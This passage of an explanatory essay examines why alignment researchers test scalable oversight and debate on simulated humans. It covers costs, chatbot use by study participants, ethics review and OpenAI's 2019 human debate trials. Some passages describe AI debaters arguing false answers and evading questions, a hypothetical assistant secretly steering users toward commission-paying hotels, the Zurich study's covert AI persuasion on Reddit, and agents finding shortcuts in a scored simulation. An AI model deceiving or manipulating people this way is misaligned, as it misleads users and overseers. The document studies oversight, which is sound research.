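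In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using two small models as supervisor and student. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and had recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents recovered 0.97 in five days. The simulation made this possible because the true labels were known, so a server could score everything the agents tried.

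The agents also found shortcuts unrelated to supervision. For instance, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct. Their best method carried over to new mathematics and coding data. But when the researchers tried another leading method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been due to chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method badly. Still, a high score in the simulation didn't transfer directly to a larger model, and it is even weaker evidence that a person could supervise one.

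Simulation also lets experimenters vary the judge while keeping everything else the same. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as "stand-ins for human judges" in debates on nine tasks. The four judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini Pro 1.5, which also played the debaters. The study took about 5 million model calls. On most tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

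*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) went further and treated success as a function of the gap in ability. The researchers measured this gap in Elo points, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. They considered a chain of trusted models, each overseeing a stronger one. With 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in three other games. Researchers can't recruit human judges at fixed intervals of general ability, let alone people 400 points below a system that doesn't exist yet.

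A weak model differs from a person in more than ability. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their model judges had learned mostly to answer questions and were unfamiliar with judging debates, so they called for comparisons with human judges. Two models from the same family may also have no real conflict of aims. If the stronger one always tries to be right, the weaker one's best policy is to accept whatever it says, and there is nothing to oversee. Experimenters usually create the conflict by ordering a model to argue for a wrong answer. This is a useful stress test, but an AI system that misleads people for reasons of its own might do it quite differently.

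### When the judge really will be an AI

These objections all assume that the model is standing in for a person. Some researchers reply that AI judges will do most of the supervising in practice, so they are the right thing to test.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that developers already rely substantially on ratings from experts, language models or both for work a program can't easily check, such as creative writing. Human labels also become outdated, because annotators usually rate a batch of answers in advance and training then changes the model that writes the answers.

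The paper tested five pairings of a weak judge with a stronger model, such as Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where software can check every answer. In three pairings, adding a critic's comments made the judge more accurate than in consultancy, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. This was mostly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers. Debate had no effect in the other two pairings, where the critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise the critics' objections instead of checking them. A study of people could not have produced these findings, because they are about particular models.

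But developers still need a way to tell whether an AI judge is good enough to use. Software can check this on programming problems, which is why the paper used them. The results may not carry over to work that no program can check, where developers most need better labels. In such work, AI judges can only be measured against human judgment, which is often not a firm standard. *Judging the Judges* (2024) tested 11 model judges on a deliberately simple task on which people mostly agree. It warns that judges become hard to evaluate at all on tasks where people often disagree.

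An AI judge therefore still needs people, but their work changes. Instead of labelling every answer, they write the grading rules and check a sample of verdicts. For simple tasks, this may take only a few annotators and an afternoon. It is much harder when the person checking the verdicts couldn't have assessed the answers herself, as may happen with the design of a drug trial. She may approve a judge because its reasons sound right, just as an annotator may reward an answer for sounding right. Whether she can tell a sound verdict from a merely plausible one depends on her as well as on the AI judge, so a test has to include people like her.

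## How much money and time does a human study take?

A simulated human is usually far cheaper than a real one. The clearest price comparison comes from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used paid annotators to check the language models in its simulator. Human comparisons of 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers for training cost $3,000, and each human evaluation of a finished model on 805 requests cost $242. Both work out at $300 per 1,000 judgments. The language models that replaced people in the evaluations cost $12 per 1,000 judgments, and the version that produced training labels cost $6.

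Training was cheap too. Most of the methods took under two hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. That is at most 16 processor-hours, or $80 even at $5 per processor-hour. A researcher who changed one setting and retrained the model would have paid about three times as much for the $242 human evaluation as for the training. But this model was small, with 7 billion parameters. Training the largest models takes thousands of processors for weeks or months, and $242 would be a negligible part of the cost.

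### The price of one experiment

Training labels are only one use of people. Suppose researchers want to know whether reading a debate helps someone judge an AI system's answer. Without the debate, people are right half the time, and the researchers hope that the debate raises this to 60%. They randomly assign participants to two groups, or arms, and each person judges one answer. Researchers usually recruit enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number needed in each arm is:

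$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. The second bracket reflects how much individual verdicts vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the expected gain, detecting a small effect takes many participants. If the debate raised accuracy by only five points, each arm would need about 1,560 people. Having each person judge several answers would reduce the number of people needed.

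Gröner and Chiou (2026) paid participants $6 for a half-hour online session in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. At that rate, a study with two arms of 385 people would pay its 770 participants about $4,600. According to *What is your pricing?*, Prolific adds a fee of one third for academics, which raises the total to about $6,200, and 43% for companies.

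Some of the data will be unusable. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people to edit AI-written summaries and kept 30 of them, or 39%. Twelve did not finish, 18 finished in under five minutes, and 16 left the first summary unchanged, which the researchers took as a sign that they weren't trying. With the same losses, the debate experiment would need about 1,950 recruits, which would cost $11,700 in pay, or $15,600 with the academic fee. This estimate is pessimistic because Prolific doesn't charge for people who quit and other researchers might exclude fewer of those who finish. It is still a better basis for a budget than the $4,600, which would be enough only if every participant made an effort.

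Prices also depend heavily on who takes part. Prolific recommends paying at least $12 an hour. Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI systems, pays its experts much more. Fortune (2026) reported an average of $86 an hour for Mercor's own contractors, while Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for AI trainers in general at $31 in early 2026, within a range from $12 to over $200. Mercor's advertisements offer $50 to $140 an hour to specialists such as lawyers and financial analysts (*Expert Model Trainer*), and $128 an hour to doctors for a research survey of up to 30 minutes (*Physician*).

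The table applies these rates to both kinds of work. For the short judgments, the assumed pace is about 50 seconds per comparison, as implied by the AlpacaFarm annotators' median pay of $21 an hour.

| Who takes part | Cost per hour | 1,000 short judgments | 770 half-hour sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants, with academic fee | $16 | $230 | $6,200 |
| AlpacaFarm's annotators (2023) | $21 | $300 | $8,100 |
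| AI trainers, on average | $31 | $440 | $11,900 |
| Mercor's contractors, on average | $86 | $1,230 | $33,100 |
| Physicians | $128 | $1,830 | $49,300 |

The Mercor figures include only contractors' pay, not what the company charges its customers. The cost estimate for expert labels is also too low, because a lawyer needs more than 50 seconds to check a legal brief.

The $12 for 1,000 model judgments is a 2023 price. A model judge that reads a whole debate and reasons at length could cost several times as much as one that compares two short answers, because it processes far more text. But the price would have to rise about 19-fold to match the lowest human price in the table, and about 150-fold to match the price for physicians.

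These sums are large for a small university project. A call for proposals from psychologists at the University of Amsterdam (2026) normally allows about €1,000 of Prolific time per project. That would buy roughly 200 half-hour sessions, about a quarter of what the debate experiment needs before any exclusions.

### Why time may matter more than money

Online recruitment can be fast. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,500 Prolific workers for a survey on a single day in July 2026. The debate experiment needs 385 hours of participants' time, but hundreds of people can take part at once.

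Developing a training method is slower because it needs repeated rounds of human feedback. At AlpacaFarm's pace, 10,000 comparisons take about 143 hours, or nine hours for each of its 16 annotators. Dubois and colleagues first had to select those 16 from 34 candidates, using a 25-question test and keeping the people who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. One round is manageable, but labels can become outdated whenever researchers change the method. Twenty rounds of new labels would cost $60,000 with people and $1,200 with simulated annotators, which are also available at any time. Dubois and colleagues therefore intended researchers to refine a method in simulation and then train the final version on human feedback, so that they pay human annotators only once.

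Experiments in which people interact with an AI system also need working software. Gröner and Chiou built their own platform, on which a model wrote summaries, learned from each participant's edits and adapted the next summary while the participant waited. One version of the system needed an extra step and took longer to load. The researchers had to exclude more people from the group that used it, and suspect the longer wait was the reason. They couldn't have found this problem in their earlier simulation, because simulated participants don't become impatient.

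Pilot studies also take time, and they can mislead. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) spent April and May 2025 testing a survey on 88 student volunteers. They then found that online participants did things the students had not, such as browsing other websites halfway through.

Experts are harder to find than crowd workers. Traditional recruiting firms take months to find specialists, according to *Mercor* (Kim, 2026), an investment analysis of the company of that name. An agency with a ready pool can shorten the wait for customers who can afford it. Demand for experts is also growing in research on language generation. *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026) describes a shift from crowd workers who give overall ratings to knowledgeable people who mark specific errors, because modern models write fluently and their remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

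By the time a study appears, the model it tested may be obsolete. Gröner and Chiou's 2026 paper tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Xu and Malkin collected their main data in July and August 2025, and every major provider released new models before Xu and Malkin finished their analysis. Researchers who use simulated humans can rerun an experiment on a new model, often within days.

How much this matters depends on the question. A result about whether one assistant gives good advice can become outdated when that assistant is replaced. Because people change more slowly than models, a result about whether they fall for a confident but false argument should last longer. Xu and Malkin make a similar case for their own study, which was more about how people use AI than about the models themselves.

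### Making sure that participants answer for themselves

Researchers now have to check that participants are answering for themselves and not using a chatbot. If a participant pastes a debate into ChatGPT and copies its verdict, the experiment measures ChatGPT's judgment instead of the participant's. The problem is worse if participants who aren't shown a debate use ChatGPT, because they will seem to judge well unaided and the debate will look useless.

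*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems, people who use AI to help with their answers and programs that complete surveys on their own. Two of the researchers have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is sound, and the evidence on the two problems differs.

Estimates of how many online participants use AI to answer vary with the platform and the detection method. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded the keystrokes of 928 participants in three Prolific studies. Despite measures to deter cheating, about 9% submitted text that they apparently hadn't typed themselves. Xu and Malkin gave the same survey about drones and privacy to people on two platforms, paying $15 an hour. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical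 Turk, mostly for repeated copying and pasting, but couldn't confirm that those people had used AI. Each group had only about 50 people, though sampling error can't explain a gap that wide.

The most direct and most reassuring evidence comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched chats to studies by time. Although 68% of them had used ChatGPT on a study, it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those cases. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because the data don't cover other AI services, which most of these people also used. But weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than the average Prolific worker does.

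AI help could still be a problem for tests of debate. It was more common in longer and better-paid studies, so the rate in a half-hour experiment may be well above 1%. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and a verdict on a debate is a choice. Prolific introduced a check for AI-written answers in May 2025, but it covers only open-ended questions. Researchers rarely catch the problem themselves. They approved payment for 99.6% of the affected submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI.

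Asher and colleagues found that the participants they flagged for cheating outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. They estimate that undetected cheating at the 9% rate can shrink an effect by 10% and raise the required sample by up to 30%. With a 30% increase, the debate experiment would need about 1,000 usable participants instead of 770 and would cost a university about $8,000 before other exclusions. If the cheating rate is nearer 1%, the extra cost is minor.

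Fully automated respondents are rarer, at least on the better platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automation in 11 to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk, but in 1% or fewer elsewhere. Most of the detected responses appeared to come from old-fashioned scripts. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier built an AI agent that passed standard survey checks, objects in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outsiders can't verify the results without access to the tool.

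Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, using tests that they have published. They first gave the tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. On Prolific, 6% failed, and chance could explain the difference from the in-person rate. On Mechanical Turk, 41% failed. Some of those who failed may be people who pasted in text, but the data are poor either way. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026, so researchers new to the platform can no longer recruit annotators there, as AlpacaFarm did.

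Zhang and colleagues also had an expert design an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and it escaped detection every time. The agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people about 8, and it cost $6.23 to run, while human participants earned $1. The researchers conclude that nobody could make money from such an agent. That is true of a $1 survey, but a physician earns $64 for a half-hour session, so studies that pay for expertise offer cheats a much better return.

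Recruiting outside a managed platform can leave researchers with data they can't trust. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers publicised through professional networks and social media in September 2025. They received 32 responses in the first three weeks and 2,334 by the fourth, and suspected that AI had generated most of them.

Precautions against AI-written answers help, but they take work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written text, which someone then had to identify, exclude or analyse separately. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the number they detected using it fell from four to none, though that could be chance. Blocking copy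 and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful, because 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. In opinion polling, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) finds that no single method reliably solves the problem.

Paying more up front may be the cheapest precaution against poor data. Gordon and colleagues found that platforms with their own participant panels charged more per response but were the most economical once poor data was removed. This result favours Prolific, which paid for the study, but it fits the failure rates that Zhang and colleagues found.

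### How much of the pattern does cost explain?

Cost is a good explanation for why researchers use simulated humans while a method is still changing. It also explains why a small university group might never run a large experiment, especially one that needs doctors or lawyers. And it fits the recent fall in human evaluation in language-generation papers. Model judges had become a cheap alternative, so researchers had a reason to use people less even if people hadn't become more expensive.

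Money is a poor explanation for why large AI companies don't test finished methods on people, because they already buy large amounts of human judgment. Mercor says it pays its contractors about $2 million a day, according to Fortune, which is enough to run the $15,600 version of the debate experiment more than 120 times. Yet OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments and Anthropic's automated follow-up both used small models as the supervisors, and saving a few thousand dollars can't have been the reason. More plausible reasons are that simulation is faster, provides known answers, and lets researchers adjust the supervisors.

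Cost also can't explain why researchers leave human data unused after paying for it. Yang and colleagues found 179 papers that had both human and model ratings but didn't compare them. In most of these papers, the comparison would have taken an afternoon and cost almost nothing.

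## Does ethics review hold researchers back?

Ethics review is only a small part of why alignment researchers use simulated humans, though it can delay an experiment by several weeks. Most labelling work needs no review under US rules, and most debate experiments would qualify for an exemption. The rules usually don't apply to companies that pay for their own studies.

### When a study needs approval

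The main US rules are known as the Common Rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), federal agencies first published them in 1991 and made few changes until a major revision in 2017. Ethics review boards, or IRBs, apply them. The definitions in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lead a researcher through five questions:

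1. Does the rule apply? It covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Many universities extend similar standards to all their research, whoever pays for it.
2. Is the project research? It must be a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A team that wants to know whether debate helps people judge AI answers is doing research. A company that asks customers about its app only to fix the app may not be.
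3. Does it have human subjects? A human subject is a living person about whom the researcher obtains information, either by interacting with them and using the results or by handling private information that identifies them.
4. Is it exempt? Some low-risk studies with human subjects don't need ordinary review.
5. If it isn't exempt, who reviews it? A board's chair or an experienced member can approve many minimal-risk studies alone, which is called expedited review. Other studies go to a meeting of the full board.

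Two exemptions fit most rating and judging tasks. One covers research that involves only surveys, interviews, educational tests or watching public behaviour. The other covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand. The interventions must be brief, harmless and painless, with no lasting ill effects and nothing likely to offend or embarrass. HHS gives playing an online game as an example, and reading debates for half an hour is similar.

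Both exemptions also have a privacy condition. Researchers can meet it by keeping records that don't identify anyone, or by collecting only answers that wouldn't harm participants if they leaked. If neither is possible, a board has to check the privacy protections in what is called a limited review.

A full board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge the study could produce. Under the rule, it should not count the long-range effects of applying that knowledge as a risk. A board therefore shouldn't reject a study of AI persuasion because propagandists might use the findings.

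### Three alignment experiments

Suppose a university laboratory building the holiday assistant pays a worker to choose which of two answers better meets a user's request. The laboratory interacts with her and uses her choices, but they are information about the answers rather than about her. On a narrow reading of the rule, she is not a human subject and the work needs no review. But preference learning is closer to human-subjects research than most labelling is, because a preference is partly a fact about the person who holds it. If the laboratory asked which holiday she would enjoy herself, and studied how tastes vary with age, she would be a subject.

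A debate experiment mainly measures how accurately people judge, so the participants are clearly human subjects. The study would normally be exempt if they are adults who agree to take part and the records are anonymous. An AI system arguing for a false answer doesn't make the study deceptive as long as participants know that one side is wrong. The exemption for benign interventions applies only to adults, so it wouldn't cover the idea from OpenAI's weak-to-strong researchers of having third-grade children supervise a strong model.

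The third laboratory wants to test whether people notice when the assistant secretly steers them towards a hotel that pays commission. Because the study involves deception, it keeps the exemption only if participants agree in advance that they may be misled or kept unaware of its purpose. The manipulation must also be harmless. Steering someone towards a slightly worse hotel in a made-up booking might qualify, but encouraging false beliefs about their health would not.

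| Experiment | Is the information about the person? | Likely route under the Common Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A worker labels training data | Usually not | No review |
| Adults judge AI debates | Yes | Exempt |
| A model secretly manipulates users | Yes | Expedited or full review, unless users agreed to deception and it is harmless |

Telling people about the manipulation might ruin the third experiment. A board can waive informed consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare, and the study isn't practicable without it. Researchers can therefore run some covert experiments, but they have to persuade a board first.

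The UK has no general equivalent of the Common Rule for behavioural research. Universities and funders require ethics review through their own policies, while separate laws cover areas such as drug trials. There is no national list of exempt categories, so a British researcher has to find out how her own university would treat the debate experiment.

### Are crowd workers human subjects?

The labelling case is disputed. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) argues that the Common Rule's drafters did not anticipate online crowdsourcing, which leaves workers at risk in tasks that researchers treat as routine. It calls on researchers to assess those risks against the principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 document on which the rule is based. The *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide for researchers who work with language models, summarises the paper's position as being that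 crowd workers count as participants because researchers study their behaviour as well as their output, and that paying them doesn't remove the need for approval.

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) argue in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that workers who only label data are not human subjects. They point out that researchers often label small datasets themselves, and that nobody thinks a researcher who does this is experimenting on herself. If she then hires someone to do the same task, that worker is extra research staff. They add that if providing information for a study were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one.

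Kaushik and colleagues count workers as human subjects when the research is about the workers. In one example, researchers paid one group to write questions about a passage and another to write questions that would fool a model, then compared the two sets of questions. Review boards don't all use this test. Kaushik and colleagues quote a Whittier College policy under which interviews about things or products, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may not count as human subjects research. Loyola University's policy counted any project in which researchers interact with people through surveys or assessments and publish the data.

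Kaushik and colleagues interpret the rule more convincingly, because its definition of a human subject depends on whom the information is about. But their argument doesn't address the concern about harm. They cite a study in which workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, which can be unpleasant work whether or not the workers count as subjects. Kaushik and colleagues would protect such workers through employment law and workplace standards. The *Ethics Whitepaper* points out that crowd workers often lack basic workplace rights and have no way to seek redress, so many of them don't have the protections this solution relies on.

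A study of crowdworkers may also escape ethics review if two teams split the work. One team can collect labels, train a model on them, and release the data with anonymous worker codes, and a second team can then use the data to study the workers. It may be that neither team needs review, although a single team that did both jobs would. Kaushik and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used released datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written a text. In alignment, one team could release preference labels and another could use them to work out which annotators are easiest to mislead. Kaushik and colleagues propose preventing this by adding "releases" to the uses of information that make someone a human subject. They admit that this wouldn't stop one team from splitting its own project in two without releasing anything.

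Authors often decide for themselves that their annotators are not human subjects. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had people rate rewritten safety policies and cites its institution's guidelines, which don't require review for this kind of paid annotation. *ReasoningShield* (2025) takes the same view of experts who labelled text for safety, and *MemArena* (2026) sought no review for three unpaid annotators who graded a model's answers. These decisions are defensible on the narrow reading.

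Some of the other reasons are weaker. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) says the annotation was "innocuous", and *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) says rating proposed drug molecules carried no risk. Low risk doesn't determine whether someone is a human subject, but both papers may have reached the right conclusion, since their experts were assessing texts and molecules. *A$^3$Bench* (2026) argues that the people who labelled its videos were not subjects, then mentions 34 others who answered multiple-choice questions about videos on an anonymous webpage. If the purpose was to measure human performance, those 34 were subjects, although the study would probably have been exempt.

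Shmueli and colleagues looked at three leading language-technology conferences from 2015 to 2020 and found 703 papers that used crowdsourcing. Only 14, or 2%, mentioned ethics approval or an exemption. Others may have had approval without reporting it, and many wouldn't have needed it. Even so, review seems to rarely get in the way of hiring people to label data.

### How long does review take?

Ohio State University estimates that researchers typically wait around three weeks to learn whether a study is exempt, though the time varies with the office's workload and the quality of the application. Expedited review requires a more detailed application but only one reviewer. Full review requires a board meeting. If the board meets monthly, a researcher who just misses a meeting waits about a month for a vote, and longer if the board asks for changes. The Common Rule sets no time limit for any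 of these steps.

A researcher who plans ahead can manage a three-week wait. The three largest machine-learning conferences usually have deadlines in late January (ICML), May (NeurIPS) and late September (ICLR), so someone who misses one can try another about four months later. An exempt determination at Ohio State's pace would take less than a fifth of that time, and she could build her experiment's software while she waits. But if she decides two weeks before a deadline that her paper needs a human study, the wait alone would make her miss it. Review can also take far longer than recruiting participants online.

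Much of this delay comes from universities' own policies. Federal regulations don't require anyone other than the investigator to decide whether a study is exempt, according to HHS guidance, although Kaushik and colleagues write that only a board can certify this. HHS advises against letting investigators decide alone because they have a conflict of interest, but it suggests that a university could have them complete a checklist, file it and start immediately. The guidance refers to an older version of the rule, but the current version still requires a board only for exempt studies that need a limited review.

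Many universities don't let researchers decide on their own that a study is exempt from ethics review. The University of Virginia forbids it. Under the University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes*, researchers assess their own study with an online tool and staff then verify the result. These checks protect participants from a researcher's wishful thinking, but even the simplest debate experiment has to wait for staff to confirm that it is exempt.

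Changes to a study can cause further delays. Once a board has approved a study, investigators need its agreement before changing anything, except to remove an immediate danger to participants. Minor changes can go through expedited review. The requirement could still be a nuisance in alignment research, where a company may replace the model under test halfway through a study. Researchers running exempt studies need to ask only when a change might end the exemption, and swapping one debating model for a newer one probably wouldn't.

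### Researchers without a board, and companies

Some alignment researchers work independently or at small non-profits that have no ethics board. The Common Rule usually doesn't apply to them if they have no federal funding. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) advises them to follow the same practices anyway and points them to online training. They can also work with a university or pay a commercial board. WCG, a company that sells ethics review, lists the kinds of project that don't need it, including exempt research. If research falls under the rule and isn't exempt, an institution that uses an outside board must document each party's responsibilities.

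Large companies are in a similar legal position when they pay for their own experiments, unless another law applies, such as the rules on medical products. Some have voluntarily set up ethics committees. Google DeepMind, for instance, has one that reviews its studies of human behaviour. A voluntary committee can be as strict as a university's, but the Common Rule doesn't require it to include an outsider.

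Partnerships between companies and universities can leave a gap in ethics review. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread through posts. Cornell University researchers worked on the project, but the university's ethics board decided it didn't fall under its review because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. This division of labour had much the same effect as the loophole Kaushik and colleagues describe.

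Legal requirements therefore can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic used small models as supervisors in their weak-to-strong experiments. A company might still avoid human studies for fear of bad publicity or lawsuits, especially if the study involves manipulation.

### The Zurich experiment

A study at the University of Zurich shows why such fears are reasonable. Over four months in 2024 and 2025, researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview to test how persuasive they were. People use the forum to invite others to argue against their opinions. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For others, a second model first guessed the reader's age, gender and politics from their past posts. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its users didn't know they were in an experiment. The moderators revealed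 the study in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it.

A university ethics committee considered the plan beforehand and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules. The researchers did neither, and the committee's assessment was not legally binding. The moderators also reported that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. In the United States, a study like this under the Common Rule would not have been exempt, because the participants had not agreed to be deceived. A board would have had to waive consent before the study could begin, and it could have refused.

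The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish its results. The university also said its committee would be stricter and would consult online communities before such studies. These changes may well slow down covert experiments on the public, but nobody seems to have measured the effect at Zurich or elsewhere. The changes matter little for a debate experiment with paid volunteers. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested AI persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions instead of on live users. That approach is far safer, but it can't show how people react to an AI system when they believe they are talking to a person.

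### Does review deter alignment researchers?

No study appears to isolate the effect of ethics review on whether alignment researchers test their methods on people. Measuring that effect would require data on experiments that researchers abandoned or never proposed, which published papers don't record. There also doesn't seem to be a survey of how burdensome alignment researchers expect review to be.

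The best indirect evidence comes from human-computer interaction, where human studies are the norm. Kaushik and colleagues note that researchers in that field commonly seek review even before collecting data from annotators. Many of these researchers work at the same universities as machine-learning researchers and apply to the same boards. If review were the main obstacle, human studies should be rare in their field too.

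This comparison can't rule out a smaller effect. A researcher in human-computer interaction may have an old application to adapt and colleagues who know what the review board wants. Someone who has only trained models has to learn what counts as minimal risk and how to write a consent form, and she may overestimate the work involved. The work she expects could deter her more than the three-week wait.

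Ethics review can involve little work. Gröner and Chiou, who compared simulated and real participants in a writing task, had approval from Arizona State University's board and obtained consent through an online tick box. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) used several simulated robot tasks to test a method that learns from ratings such as "bad" or "good". They used scripted ratings for most of the work and ran an ethics-approved study with real people on two tasks. These examples show that review is compatible with ordinary alignment research, but they don't show how many other teams gave up on human studies.

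Even regulators have little evidence about how well parts of the ethics review system work. Molly Klote, who used to work at the federal office that oversees the rules, doubted that limited review achieved its purpose but "didn't have any data" (Retraction Watch, 2025).

A change in the rules may provide better evidence. HHS says in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it is considering wider exemptions for low-risk research and easier approval of trivial changes to a study. Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reported in October that the plan was still a statement of intent, with no full text of the new exemptions. He added that HHS expects some studies to receive less oversight, and that institutions may apply the changes differently.

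Wider exemptions would make little difference to debate experiments, which are mostly exempt already. It would be more informative if some universities let researchers start such studies as soon as they filed a checklist. If human studies of alignment methods then became more common there than at universities that kept a three-week wait, that would be the first direct evidence that review had been holding researchers back.

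## Do publication venues, reviewers and training discourage human studies?

Publication venues, reviewers and training probably discourage human studies to some extent, but there is little direct evidence. The big machine-learning conferences accept human studies of alignment methods, and one such study has won an award. But simulation usually makes it easier to meet these conferences' requirements, because authors work to fixed deadlines and have to compare each new method with several others. Training also matters, because most alignment researchers come from machine learning, which doesn't usually teach people to run experiments on human judgment.

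### The 2019 call for social scientists

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, raised the training problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, published in the peer-reviewed online journal Distill. They argued that many open questions in alignment concern human reasoning and bias, and that a background in machine learning wasn't enough to study them. They wrote that they couldn't spell out all the experiments the field needed because they themselves lacked experience outside machine learning.

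"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed having people play every role in a debate, so that a social scientist could run the experiment without any knowledge of AI. Researchers in human-computer interaction similarly test a product before it is built by having a hidden person simulate it, but participants in the debate experiment would know that people were playing the AI roles.

Irving and Askell's informal trials show why they wanted help. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them had to lie about it. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each debater. The honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details quickly. An AI system might not find this hard, so honest AI debaters might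 not win even if honest people do.

In another trial, experts debated a question from theoretical computer science in front of a lay judge, who picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout.

Designing a better experiment was difficult because the requirements conflict. The experimenters must know the right answer, but the wrong one has to be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but she still needs some facts she can check. Experts with enough knowledge may be poor liars, and an honest debater's win against a poor liar is weak evidence. Researchers would have to train the debaters before they could measure the judges' performance, and might have to retrain them whenever the task changed.

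When OpenAI announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, it said it planned to hire social scientists to work on the paper's questions full time. It had also helped organise a workshop at Stanford University's centre for the behavioural sciences.

### What happened when people played the AI

OpenAI ran human debates in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe an early design much like a standard psychology experiment. Two debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk read the transcripts and chose an answer. The researchers planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that could be right or wrong.

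The team soon dropped this design. It reported that the workers rushed, so their judgments were poor. The team then switched to very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. Statistical comparisons were also too slow for a team that wanted to keep changing the rules. It set a simpler target, that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and started running most debates internally.

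Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it doesn't). Dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or claimed to have meant something else. The researchers then made each round focus on one disputed claim. They also let debaters cross-examine an earlier "copy" of their opponent, played in one version by a teammate who couldn't confer, so a debater who kept changing the story would probably contradict the copy. This helped, but the team had already found that a dishonest debater could make an argument so large that the honest one knew it was flawed but couldn't say where.

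This was a sensible way to develop a method, since there is no point in paying hundreds of judges to evaluate a debate format that its own designers can easily break. But it left the team without a fixed method, large sample or baseline comparison to submit to a conference. They posted their results on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. None of their reasons for abandoning the original experiment involved reviewers.

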